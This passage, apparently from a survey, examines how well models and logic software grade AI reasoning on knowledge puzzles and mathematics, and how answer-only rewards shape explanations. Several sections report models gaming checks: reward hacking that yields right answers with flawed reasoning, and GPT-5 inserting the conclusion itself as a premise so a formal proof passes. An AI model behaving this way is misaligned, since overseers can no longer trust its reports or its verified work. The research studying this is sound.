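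Some of the deduction questions proposed a wrong answer, and the model had to say whether it was true or false. GPT-4o correctly said "False" 97.0% of the time, but its reasoning was correct only 68.3% of the time. A model can reason wrongly and still answer these questions correctly. For example, if an apple is in the office and the question proposes the kitchen, a model that wrongly places the apple in the garden will also answer "False". The gap was wider on multiple-choice deduction questions where the right option was "Something else", which a model can also choose after faulty reasoning. On those, GPT-4o answered correctly 83.7% of the time and reasoned correctly 41.8% of the time.

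On true-or-false questions that proposed the right answer, GPT-4o's scores for answers and reasoning were much closer, at 67.7% and 59.3%. GPT-3.5's reasoning was right more often than its answers, 48.7% of the time compared with 16.3%. Song and colleagues noticed that models sometimes guessed before reasoning, and sometimes reasoned correctly but gave no final choice or the wrong one.

A right answer is also weaker evidence of a sound solution when the problem is harder. Zheng and colleagues had mathematicians search for errors in solutions from open Qwen and Llama models that ended in the right answer. The mathematicians found at least one error in 3.5% of the solutions to school arithmetic problems and in 18.8% of those to competition problems. For two harder sets with many olympiad problems, the figures were 32.2% and 51.8%.

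### Judging a step without reading ahead

A grader who has already read the whole explanation may excuse a step because it turns out well. Do and colleagues call this hindsight bias. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation, shows the grader the question, the steps so far and the step to be judged, but nothing after it. In their notation, the verdict on step k is

Eval(Step_k | Q, C_<k),

where Q is the question and C_<k stands for steps 1 to k − 1.

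This bias can easily arise in puzzles about knowledge, because what someone knows changes as the puzzle goes on. Suppose the invented explanation continued with a valid sentence: "Alice and Bob then step forward, so Carol knows that exactly two children are muddy." A grader who had read it might accept the earlier claim that Carol knows she is clean, although Carol only knows this one round later. Without having read it, the grader would have to ask what rules out 111 at the earlier stage, and would find nothing.

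Do and colleagues tested the method on 200 mathematics solutions in which teachers had labelled each step. They compared the teachers' labels with those of seven model graders, using a score that weights good and bad steps equally and has a maximum of 1. For the small model Phi-3.5-mini, hiding the later steps raised the score from 0.48 to 0.61 on school arithmetic and from 0.44 to 0.64 on competition problems. GPT-4o improved by only 0.01 to 0.02, and two other large models scored very slightly lower on the competition problems.

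The gains for small models may not all come from avoiding hindsight. Judging one step at a time also gives the grader a shorter text and a simpler task, which would help a weak model anyway. A fairer comparison would show the grader the whole solution but ask about one step at a time.

Hiding the later steps can also make it harder to judge whether a step helps, since this may become clear only afterwards. Zhou and colleagues' test of relevance requires the later steps. Whether a step is valid depends only on what comes before it, so it seems best to judge validity without reading ahead and usefulness at the end.

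### How reliable people are

Researchers usually check model graders against people, but people also disagree. Mondorf and Plank measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when errors are rare. If two graders each mark 5% of replies at random, they will agree on about 90% of them, but κ, which corrects for chance, will be about 0. The two students who labelled the TruthQuest replies reached a κ of 0.70 overall, which is usually considered substantial agreement. A GPT-4 grader reached only 0.34 against the human labels. It found roughly the same mix of errors across all the replies, but its labels for individual replies often differed from the human ones. Such a grader can be good enough to describe a model's errors overall and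 still be unreliable for any particular explanation.

Experts also disagree when grading mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level training grade each solution, adding up to two more graders until three agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three graders agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three graders had all agreed on 48–67% of the flawed ones and 80–96% of the sound ones. The graders also hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

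The resulting test, ProcessBench, has 3,400 solutions in which a model must find the earliest error or report that there is none. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used it to evaluate a new way of training step graders. Because ProcessBench leaves out solutions the experts disagreed on, it probably makes grading look easier than it is.

### How well models find errors

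For Hard2Verify, a more difficult test, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 42% of them wrong. A step had to be justified as well as true, so "X follows from Y" was not marked correct if Y lacked support.

The score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the percentage of correct steps that a grader passes and b is the percentage of wrong steps that it catches. A grader that passes every step scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 50. The table includes some of Pandit and colleagues' 29 graders and newer ones that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026.

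| Grader | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | Pandit and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | Pandit and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | Pandit and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | Pandit and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | Pandit and colleagues |

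Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step, while Wang and colleagues asked for a list of defects and told the graders to leave out vague ones. The second prompt makes it easier for a grader to skip a step, so the two results don't show that Gemini got worse between versions 2.5 and 3.1. The form of the question also mattered within Pandit and colleagues' study. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 at finding the first error when asked for it directly, but 62.8 when the researchers inferred it from the model's verdicts on all the steps.

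Weak graders fail mainly by approving wrong steps. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better but had the same tendency. About 82% of the steps it flagged as wrong were wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

The errors that graders miss are often gaps in an argument that reads well. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left one case out of a proof by cases. The open model Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps. An incomplete list of cases is the same kind of fault as an incomplete elimination of worlds, and both are easy to miss because everything written down is correct and the error is an omission.

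Giving a grader more time to think helps. The open model gpt-oss-20B's score rose from 59.7 to 70.9 at its highest reasoning setting, while a majority vote among up to 16 of its quick judgments hardly helped. Wang and colleagues had more success when three copies of the larger gpt-oss-120B judged a solution independently at the high setting, and their findings were then combined or debated among the copies. The group outscored Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 8–16% of the cost of Opus.

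These scores measure only whether a grader marked the right steps, not whether its reasons were right. Those reasons are themselves an explanation, so they too may sound valid and contain an error. Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the reasons are useful. When a model retried competition problems after the group had flagged its first attempt, it solved 71.2% of them if told only which steps were wrong, and 76.2% if also told what the errors were and how serious they were.

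### False alarms and errors in plain words

A grader can also be too suspicious. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a model replace one step in each with a plausible but invalid version. Their test covers whether steps follow and whether any are missing. They call this faithfulness, though the test does not examine what produced the answer.

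| Grader | Reported an error in altered solutions | Found the exact step | Reported an error in unaltered solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The last column affects how to interpret the first. If one solution in ten contained an error, about four out of five of o4-mini's alarms would be false. Some of those alarms may point to real gaps that the original annotators let through, but it is hard to believe that 40% of the solutions have such gaps.

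GPT-4.1 missed too many errors on Hard2Verify, but here it flagged too much sound reasoning. The tasks differ, since Mittal and Arike asked it to locate an inconsistency, which may suggest that there is one. When they showed it a single step and asked whether it followed, it wrongly rejected only 11.4% of sound steps.

The invalid steps that o4-mini caught contained many more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. When it accepted an invalid step, it tended to check nothing and write that the step "directly follows". This is the most relevant result for puzzles about knowledge, because steps about who knows what are nearly all words. Model graders may therefore do worse on them than on mathematics, but none of these studies tested that. For a puzzle as small as the one with three children, listing the possible worlds is a safer check than asking a model.

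### Corrected mistakes and missing steps

Some explanations contain a mistake and later correct it. All-steps validity still counts them as invalid, which seems too strict for a reasoning trace, where a model may try an idea and drop it. Mondorf and Plank count a contradiction as an error only if the text does not address it. Wang and colleagues have graders rate each defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal, and neutral defects do not affect the score.

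A grader can test a faulty step by deleting it and checking whether the rest of the explanation still supports the answer. If a trace contains "so Carol knows she is clean; no, all three could be muddy", deleting the first half doesn't weaken the argument. But if the explanation never corrects the claim "there are two muddy children", deleting that claim leaves Carol's knowledge unexplained. The test doesn't count suppositions as errors. "Suppose Alice is clean" is false in the actual world, but the argument uses it only to find out what would follow.

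Missing steps are harder to judge, because every good explanation leaves something out. In the muddy children puzzle, "The same goes for Bob" is acceptable because Bob is in the same position as Alice, and a reader can repeat the argument with the names swapped. GPT-4's answer of "16 April" with no reasoning is unacceptable, because the reader would have to solve the whole puzzle. Between these extremes, graders have to decide how many of the missing steps a reader can reasonably fill in.

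Models tend to overrate the completeness of solutions with missing steps. Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the sound solutions and asked the graders to rate completeness from 0 to 4. At the highest deletion level, they removed 70% of the middle steps, or six of the 13 steps in a solution of median length. The average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, while a reference grader, GPT-4.1, which could see the missing steps, gave 2.2. The size of the difference is uncertain because the reference grader was not a person, but even its ratings suggest that many of the shortened solutions still read fairly well with almost half of their steps gone.

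## Checking explanations with logic software

A model checker is a program that takes a description of a situation and a formula, and works out whether the formula is true in that situation. For a puzzle about knowledge, it can list the possible worlds, and the style of an explanation does not affect the result. Someone still has to translate the English into formulas, and most of the problems with this approach come from that step.

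### What SMCDEL takes in and returns

SMCDEL is a free model checker for the logic of announcements. Gattinger, Volpe and colleagues released version 1.3.0 in April 2024. As Gattinger shows in *SMCDEL*, the program's introductory page, the three muddy children take only a few lines of input:

| Keyword | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| VARS | 1, 2, 3 | The basic facts: Alice, Bob and Carol are muddy |
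| LAW | Top | Nothing restricts the facts, so all eight worlds are possible |
| OBS | alice: 2,3; bob: 1,3; carol: 1,2 | Each child sees the other two foreheads |
| WHERE? | A formula | The program lists the worlds where the formula is true |
| VALID? | A formula | The program prints "True" if the formula holds in every world |

The formula contains the father's sentence and the rounds of silence, followed by the statement to be tested. Gattinger enters each silence as one joint announcement that none of the three children knows whether he or she is muddy. This fits the version of the puzzle in which the children respond at the same time.

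Gattinger's WHERE? example is a query for the worlds in which Alice knows whether she is muddy once the father has spoken. SMCDEL prints two worlds, 100 and 000. The first is correct because in 100 Alice sees two clean faces. The second follows from how "after ψ is announced, φ holds" is defined for these models. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) counts it as true wherever ψ is false. The result still looks like a mistake, because nobody is muddy in 000 and the father could not truthfully have spoken. A user who wants only the worlds that survive an announcement needs a different query, such as ¬[ψ]⊥, which is true exactly where ψ is true (⊥ is a statement that is always false).

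The VALID? example has the same feature. Its formula means that after the father's sentence and two rounds of silence, it is common knowledge that all three children are muddy. SMCDEL prints "True", but in seven of the eight worlds the formula is true only because one of the announcements is false there.

Behnke and colleagues describe an SMCDEL model as a set of basic facts, a formula that every possible world must satisfy (the "law"), and a list of the facts each agent can observe, so the program does not have to store a list of worlds. An agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they agree on everything the agent observes. An announcement becomes part of the law. The program keeps the law in a compressed form, which helps because 40 children would give over a trillion worlds. Behnke and colleagues prove that checking a formula on such a model is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest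 problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. It probably takes impractically long in the worst case, but puzzles with three or ten children are far too small for this to matter.

SMCDEL's ready-made program covers only knowledge and public announcements. To check the version with private envelopes, someone would have to use SMCDEL as a library and write code.

### Checking an explanation as well as an answer

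A logic solver can check an answer with one query. Sileo and Lernould labelled their puzzles this way, and they point out that the solver gets every puzzle right, although people might hesitate to credit it with a theory of mind. A query about Robert and the mirror shows that GPT-4's answer of "False" is wrong, but it can't detect that the explanation switched from everyone's forehead to Robert's, because the explanation is not part of the input.

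An explanation needs a query for each step:

1. Enter the puzzle, with the facts and who can see what.
2. Enter everything that people said or left unsaid, in order, and compute the surviving worlds after each announcement.
3. Translate each sentence of the explanation into a claim about the worlds that survive at that point. "At least two children are muddy" corresponds to a set of worlds. "Carol knows that she is clean" is a formula to test in the real world.
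4. Compare the claimed set with the computed one. List the worlds that the explanation wrongly removed and the ones it wrongly kept.
5. For each wrong claim, check whether it follows from the explanation's own earlier sentences. If it does, the mistake is inherited.

An invented explanation of the puzzle in which Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean reads, "Nobody spoke, so all three are muddy, so Alice is muddy." "Nobody spoke" means that when the father first asked, no child claimed to know.

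| Claim | Worlds it leaves | Worlds that survive | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are muddy | 111 | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110, 101, 011 |
| Alice is muddy | 110, 101, 111 | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 011 |

The software finds that four worlds remain possible, but the explanation leaves only one, and the worlds it wrongly removes include the real one, 110. Its conclusion about Alice is still correct and follows from the sentence before it, so a grader who checked only the answer or only the last inference would find no error. However, the silence alone does not show that Alice is muddy, because 011 is still possible. A valid argument must also use the fact that Alice sees a muddy Bob and a clean Carol, which leaves only 110.

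No world was wrongly kept in this example. Keeping too many worlds makes a claim weaker than it could be, but not false. After the silence, "at least one child is muddy" is still true. In puzzles about knowledge, though, keeping too many worlds can also make the next elimination wrong. Extra worlds make people look more ignorant than they are, so later statements about what they know eliminate the wrong possibilities. In the altered Cheryl's Birthday puzzle, leaving 16 October on the list, as GPT-4 did, eliminates the right answer, 16 April, at the next step.

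No published study seems to have graded chat models' explanations of the muddy children puzzle in this way. The closest work is about stories about moving objects.

### Training a verifier on computed labels

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions about what one character in a story thinks another believes. In a typical story, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and Mary then moves it to the table. The model has to say where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is, and the correct answer is the drawer. The models answered with a belief trace, which states the relevant belief after every event in the story.

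To train a verifier, Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 examples and had GPT-4o-mini write the traces. A simulator based on the logic of knowledge and belief computed the correct belief after each event, which gave every step a label without human grading. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the labels.

In the main test, a small model generated up to 1,024 traces for each question, and the verifier scored each trace. The final answer was the one whose traces had the highest total score.

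| Model | Accuracy with one trace | Accuracy with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% |

A simple majority vote among the traces did not improve accuracy, so the gains do not come just from making more attempts. However, Wu and colleagues tried four ways of combining the step scores and used the best one "for each instance", which would inflate the gains if they used the correct answers to choose it.

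The verifier also chose between candidate belief updates while the model was still writing. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 60.4% to 87.0%, but accuracy on the easiest questions, which ask where the object really is, fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. On stories a person wrote for an earlier study, Qwen3-4B improved from 84.4% to 89.4%, so the verifier is useful beyond the kind of story it was trained on.

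All these figures measure final-answer accuracy. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the winning traces were correct at every step. The labels cover only the belief a step ends with, so a step that names the right drawer for a bad reason counts as correct. The simulator is used only during training. The verifier is a language model trained on exact labels, and it can approve a wrong step like any other model grader.

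Even the labels are exact only under the rules of the stories. According to the prompt, a public claim can change what Owen thinks Liam believes, but not what Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe believes. The logic used for the muddy children puzzle doesn't limit public announcements in this way.

### Claims that still stand

*Grounded Continuation*, by He and colleagues, describes software that checks a different property. It is meant for long conversations, in which a model may rely on something the speakers have since taken back. A language model, called the interpreter, sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations. The examples below are invented.

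| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records a fact | "Nobody stepped forward." |
| Hypothesize | Records a tentative claim and its support | "Perhaps Bob didn't hear the father." |
| Support | Adds evidence for a claim | "He was looking out of the window." |
| Undermine | Adds evidence against a claim | "He turned round when the father spoke." |
| Revise | Withdraws or contradicts a claim | "No, Bob did hear him." |
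| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility nobody had considered | "There may be a mirror." |
| Resolve | Settles a claim | "We agree that Bob heard him." |
| Question | Opens a question | "Why did Bob wait?" |

The program stores the results in a dependency map, which records what each claim rests on and whether the claim is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. To check a new claim, it traces all the claims that the new one rests on, directly or indirectly. The new claim is "grounded" if all of these are still active or resolved. If somebody assumes that Bob is deaf and concludes that his silence means nothing, the program flags that conclusion when it turns out that Bob heard the father.

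A claim can be grounded without following logically from its support. Suppose the map records that "all three are muddy" rests on "nobody spoke". No one has withdrawn "nobody spoke", so the claim is grounded, but it doesn't follow, because three other worlds are still possible. Testing whether the support is sufficient would require the set of possible worlds, which the map includes but the check doesn't use.

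The interpreter can also make the opposite error, abandoning a claim that the argument still needs. "Nobody knows whether they are muddy" is true at the first request and false at the second. If the interpreter marks it as abandoned then, "at least two children are muddy" loses its support, even though it still follows from what the children did not know earlier. Recording the time in the claim, as in "nobody knew at the first request", avoids this.

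He and colleagues mainly tested whether the map helps models answer questions about information that changes. In one benchmark, later facts replace 35–40% of earlier ones. On questions that require linking several current facts, five models answered 4–13% correctly when a search supplied the facts and 64–74% when the map did. Another benchmark edits the premises of a logic problem seven times. GPT-4o got all seven versions right in 16% of cases unaided, 24% with search and 35% with the map. In long open-ended conversations, as one would expect from a tool that tracks withdrawn information, the map helped with questions whose evidence was later revised (average scores of 0.249 against 0.202 for search) but not with the others (0.347 against 0.353).

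The logic program follows links perfectly, but a language model acting as interpreter has to supply them. In a scripted conversation between three engineers, the best interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, chose exactly the right operations for 63% of the turns. GPT-4o did so for 52%, and two small open models for about 30%.

### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

Software can test whether a step follows if a person or a model first translates the step into logic. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate the steps and Z3, a solver that works out whether a formula follows from others, to test them. A step passes if it follows from what the explanation has already established. Otherwise, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, in a source document or in common sense, and the solver tries again. A step fails if it contradicts what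 came before, if the model cannot translate it, or if no suitable premise makes it follow. The paper calls the last kind of failure "ungrounded", meaning that the step lacks logical support.

In Feng and colleagues' main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step says that he is at most 18 in 2023. This follows once the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. They write that "at most 15" would contradict this premise, but someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The claim is compatible with the premises but does not follow from them, so by their own definitions it is ungrounded.

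The table shows how many explanations passed in full. The last column is a calculation from the published figures.

| Problems | Explanations that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (invented facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues say that an explanation passing the check strongly predicts a right answer. That is fair for ProofWriter, but in medicine and law the answers were nearly as accurate when the explanation failed. Their precision figure is the share of passing explanations that came with a right answer, so it does not measure how often the checker judged a step correctly.

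Most explanations leave premises unstated. When Feng and colleagues stopped the model from adding any, only 0.6–3.3% of explanations passed. But adding premises can make an invalid step valid. For example, "Nobody spoke, so all three are muddy" becomes valid with the premise "if nobody speaks, all three are muddy". In an optional second check, a model judges whether each added premise is acceptable. It rejected 4–13% of the premises that supposedly came from the context and 7–16% of those from common sense.

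Feng and colleagues also showed the model its failed steps and asked it to try again. The share of explanations that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of right answers rose or fell by less than 2 points. The model may have repaired its reasoning without changing its answers, or it may just have written explanations that were easier to translate.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next one, and has the model rewrite any step that scores too low. The score combines the solver's result with a check that the premises come from the problem or from acceptable common sense. The table gives some of the paper's results for models from 2025.

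| Model and problems | Right answers without LogicTrack | Unverified steps without it | Unverified steps with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, ProntoQA | 100% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-nano, ProofWriter | 100% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, ProntoQA | 99.0% | 64.3% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO | 79.3% | 75.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, SARA | 77.9% | 55.0% | 68.4% |

A step may go unverified because the solver refuted it, because the solver could not decide, or because the translation did not run, so an unverified step may still be valid. ProntoQA problems are chains of rules about made-up categories, such as "every dompus is a zumpus". Gemini answered 99% of these questions correctly even though nearly two-thirds of its steps went unverified, so many of the failures probably came from the checker rather than from Gemini's reasoning.

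LogicTrack improved 133 of 168 measurements across seven models and eight sets of problems. However, more verified steps do not always mean better answers. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, Gemini's share of unverified steps fell by almost 48 percentage points, but its share of right answers also fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%.

### When the translation is wrong

A solver checks the formulas it receives, so if they don't match the explanation's meaning, it can pass a bad step or reject a good one. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists some typical translation mistakes: a missing parenthesis, a dropped "for all", a premise that the problem doesn't contain, and two names for one property. If a translation uses "like" in one line and "likes" in another, the solver treats them as unrelated, and a valid inference fails.

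A missing parenthesis in a translation usually stops the program, so someone will notice it. Other translation mistakes can let the program run and give a definite answer to a different problem. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore separately reports how many translations run and how many of those lead to the right answer.

That distinction matters for the one study in which a model wrote input for SMCDEL. In *ToM-LM* (Tang and Belle, 2024), GPT-3.5 translated 200 puzzles from MindGames. SMCDEL could run 78% of the translations, but only 49% of the final answers were right, compared with 58% when GPT-3.5 answered directly. If translations that didn't run count as wrong, 98 of the 156 that ran gave the right answer, or 63%. The other 37% must contain translation errors, because SMCDEL had also computed the official answers. The true error rate is probably higher, since a wrong translation of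 a true-or-false question will often give the right answer by chance. If that happened half the time, only about a quarter of the translations that ran were correct.

After Tang and Belle trained GPT-3.5 on 150 examples, 94.5% of its translations into logic ran and 91% of the answers were right. Those examples came from the same generator as the test puzzles and used the same few sentence patterns. Free-form explanations are more varied, so the result may not hold for them.

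A single translation error can reverse the verdict on the invented explanation about Alice. "Nobody spoke" covers one request by the father. If a translator enters two rounds of silence, 111 is the only world left, and "all three are muddy" passes. In the real world, 110, the second silence could not have happened, because Alice and Bob would have spoken. SMCDEL would not flag the error, because after an announcement that is false in 110, it counts every statement as true there, including "Carol is muddy".

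A translation with contradictory premises causes a similar problem, since every statement follows from a contradiction. When Sileo and Lernould generated MindGames, they guarded against this by discarding any puzzle whose premises implied an unrelated fact.

Newer models translate much better, though some of their errors are hard to detect. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and then prove the answers. When a model did both jobs in one pass, Lean accepted 87–99% of the outputs. When the models were free to choose their answer, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were right. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically distorted translations to get a proof accepted. When the models could not find a proof, they usually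 reported that.

The results were worse when the models had to settle on a translation first and write the proof in a second stage. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these the added premise was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two stages reveals this kind of error, but it does not reveal the errors DeepSeek-R1 tended to make, which were mistranslations in the first stage. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake in a one-pass test, where it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Lean accepted the proof even though the answer was wrong, and the model that Kim and colleagues used to judge translations did not detect the change.

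Models can still write long valid deductions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, produced by AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without such a force, which also has a computer-checkable version. The formal check establishes that such a proof is valid, regardless of how well the accompanying prose explains it.

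In mathematics, the formal proof is itself the deduction, and people mainly have to confirm that the definitions and the theorem are stated as intended. An explanation in English must be translated into logic sentence by sentence, and each translation can be wrong. For the muddy children puzzle, a person can at least test the translation of the puzzle before using it to judge explanations. It should give eight possible worlds at the start, seven after the father speaks and four after the first silence.

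## How training shapes explanations and whether they are faithful

Logic software can show that a step is invalid, but not why the model wrote it. Training is probably part of the reason. Developers usually train a chat model to predict text, then to write replies that people rate highly, and then, for most newer models, to give correct answers to problems that a program can grade. None of this training requires every step of an explanation to follow from the earlier ones.

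### Predicting probable text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Published solutions to the muddy children puzzle resemble one another: nobody steps forward, so at least two children are muddy, so Alice and Bob now know. A model that has learned this pattern can produce each sentence because it usually comes after the one before. If the puzzle is changed so that the children have mirrors or receive private envelopes, the usual sentence may no longer follow logically, but it is still probable text.

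In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested a related prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: that a system trained to predict text will do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was improbable. For reversing the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

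How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, by far the most common shift online. When the shift was 12, it wrongly answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who miscounted the letters would probably produce gibberish, but GPT-4 produced a good English sentence, so its answer showed no sign of the mistake.

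These results are old, the models have been superseded, and the tasks were short and had nothing to do with knowledge. McCoy and colleagues measured a link between the probability of a text and accuracy. That the same influence makes models write invalid steps about who knows what is a conjecture, though GPT-4's mention of May and June in the altered Cheryl's Birthday puzzle would fit. The models had also learned from human ratings, but McCoy and colleagues set that training aside because it is much shorter and they expected it to matter less.

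### Ratings from people

In the next stage, people compare replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Suppose they see two explanations of what Carol knows after the first silence. One correctly concludes that she cannot yet tell whether she is clean. The other says she knows she is clean because there are two muddy children. A rater who doesn't list the possible worlds may prefer the second explanation because it is more decisive and Carol is in fact clean.

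The reward depends on what raters notice, so it could favour convincing steps over logically valid ones. For explanations about knowledge, this is inferred from how the training works, and testing it would require measuring readers' errors as well as the model's.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with right answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

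A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

The reward R_i is 1 if attempt i has the right answer and 0 otherwise, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When the advantage A_i is positive, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including its reasoning.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at "Who is muddy?" and four reach the right answer, but two of those four contain the slip from "at least two" to "two". Then μ and σ are both 0.5. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the two flawed explanations are reinforced as much as the two sound ones. Researchers disagree about the overall effect on reasoning.

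In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards based only on the final answer. On 146 competition-style problems, 80.1% of the answers were right but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning throughout, so about half of the right answers had flawed reasoning. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 of 31 answers were right, but none was supported by sound reasoning.

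Guo and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. But their figures describe models that had already finished training. Showing that the rewards caused the flaws would require the same figures from before training, when the models may have reasoned even worse. The grading was also strict, since it counted trusting a pattern found in a few cases as a flaw, even though this is often a sensible way to find an answer.

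They also warn that 57.7% of a sample of solutions used to train other models contain flaws. In their table, however, 57.7% is the share with *sound* reasoning among correct answers to problems from that collection. One of the two descriptions may be a mistake.

### The argument that answer-only rewards help

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such rewards improve reasoning although nobody checks it. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. With large groups, the average advantages are:

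- sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound attempts: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the average is positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones. For example, if p = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, sound attempts average about +0.72 and unsound ones about −0.48. Training should then make sound reasoning more common, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

This is consistent with the eight-attempt example. With the same numbers, an unsound attempt that gets the right answer still has an advantage of about +0.92. The average for unsound attempts is negative only because most of them get the answer wrong.

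So it matters which error a model tends to make. Treating "at least two" as "two" gives the right answer to "Who is muddy?" whenever exactly two children are muddy. On those puzzles, training that rewards only the final answer would encourage this error at least as much as sound reasoning. If the puzzles asked who steps forward at the second request, a model making this error would wrongly include Carol, and the same reward would discourage it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning.

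They also compared the open model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by this kind of reinforcement learning. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound. With enough attempts, the original model matched or beat the trained one on Pass@K. But the trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on problems from two recent years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. This advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a third set with many physics questions.

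The two studies measured different things:

| | Guo and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Right answers with sound reasoning | Models before and after training |
| Grader | Mathematics graduate students | An 8-billion-parameter model, asked several times |
| Measure | Share of solutions that are sound | Chance of at least one sound, right solution in K attempts |
| Finding | About half of right answers have flaws | Sound solutions become more common on hard problems |

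Both findings could be true. If the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50% during training, reasoning would have improved a great deal, but half of the right answers would still have a flaw in their reasoning. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in their own training run, where after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

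The grader is the weakest part of Wen and colleagues' evidence. It is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The step-grading studies found that small models often approve wrong steps, and this one may also be more lenient towards text in the style that reinforcement learning produces. But Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, and the model trained with reinforcement learning also scored high when a solution had to pass every repeated check.

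### A before-and-after test with an exact grader

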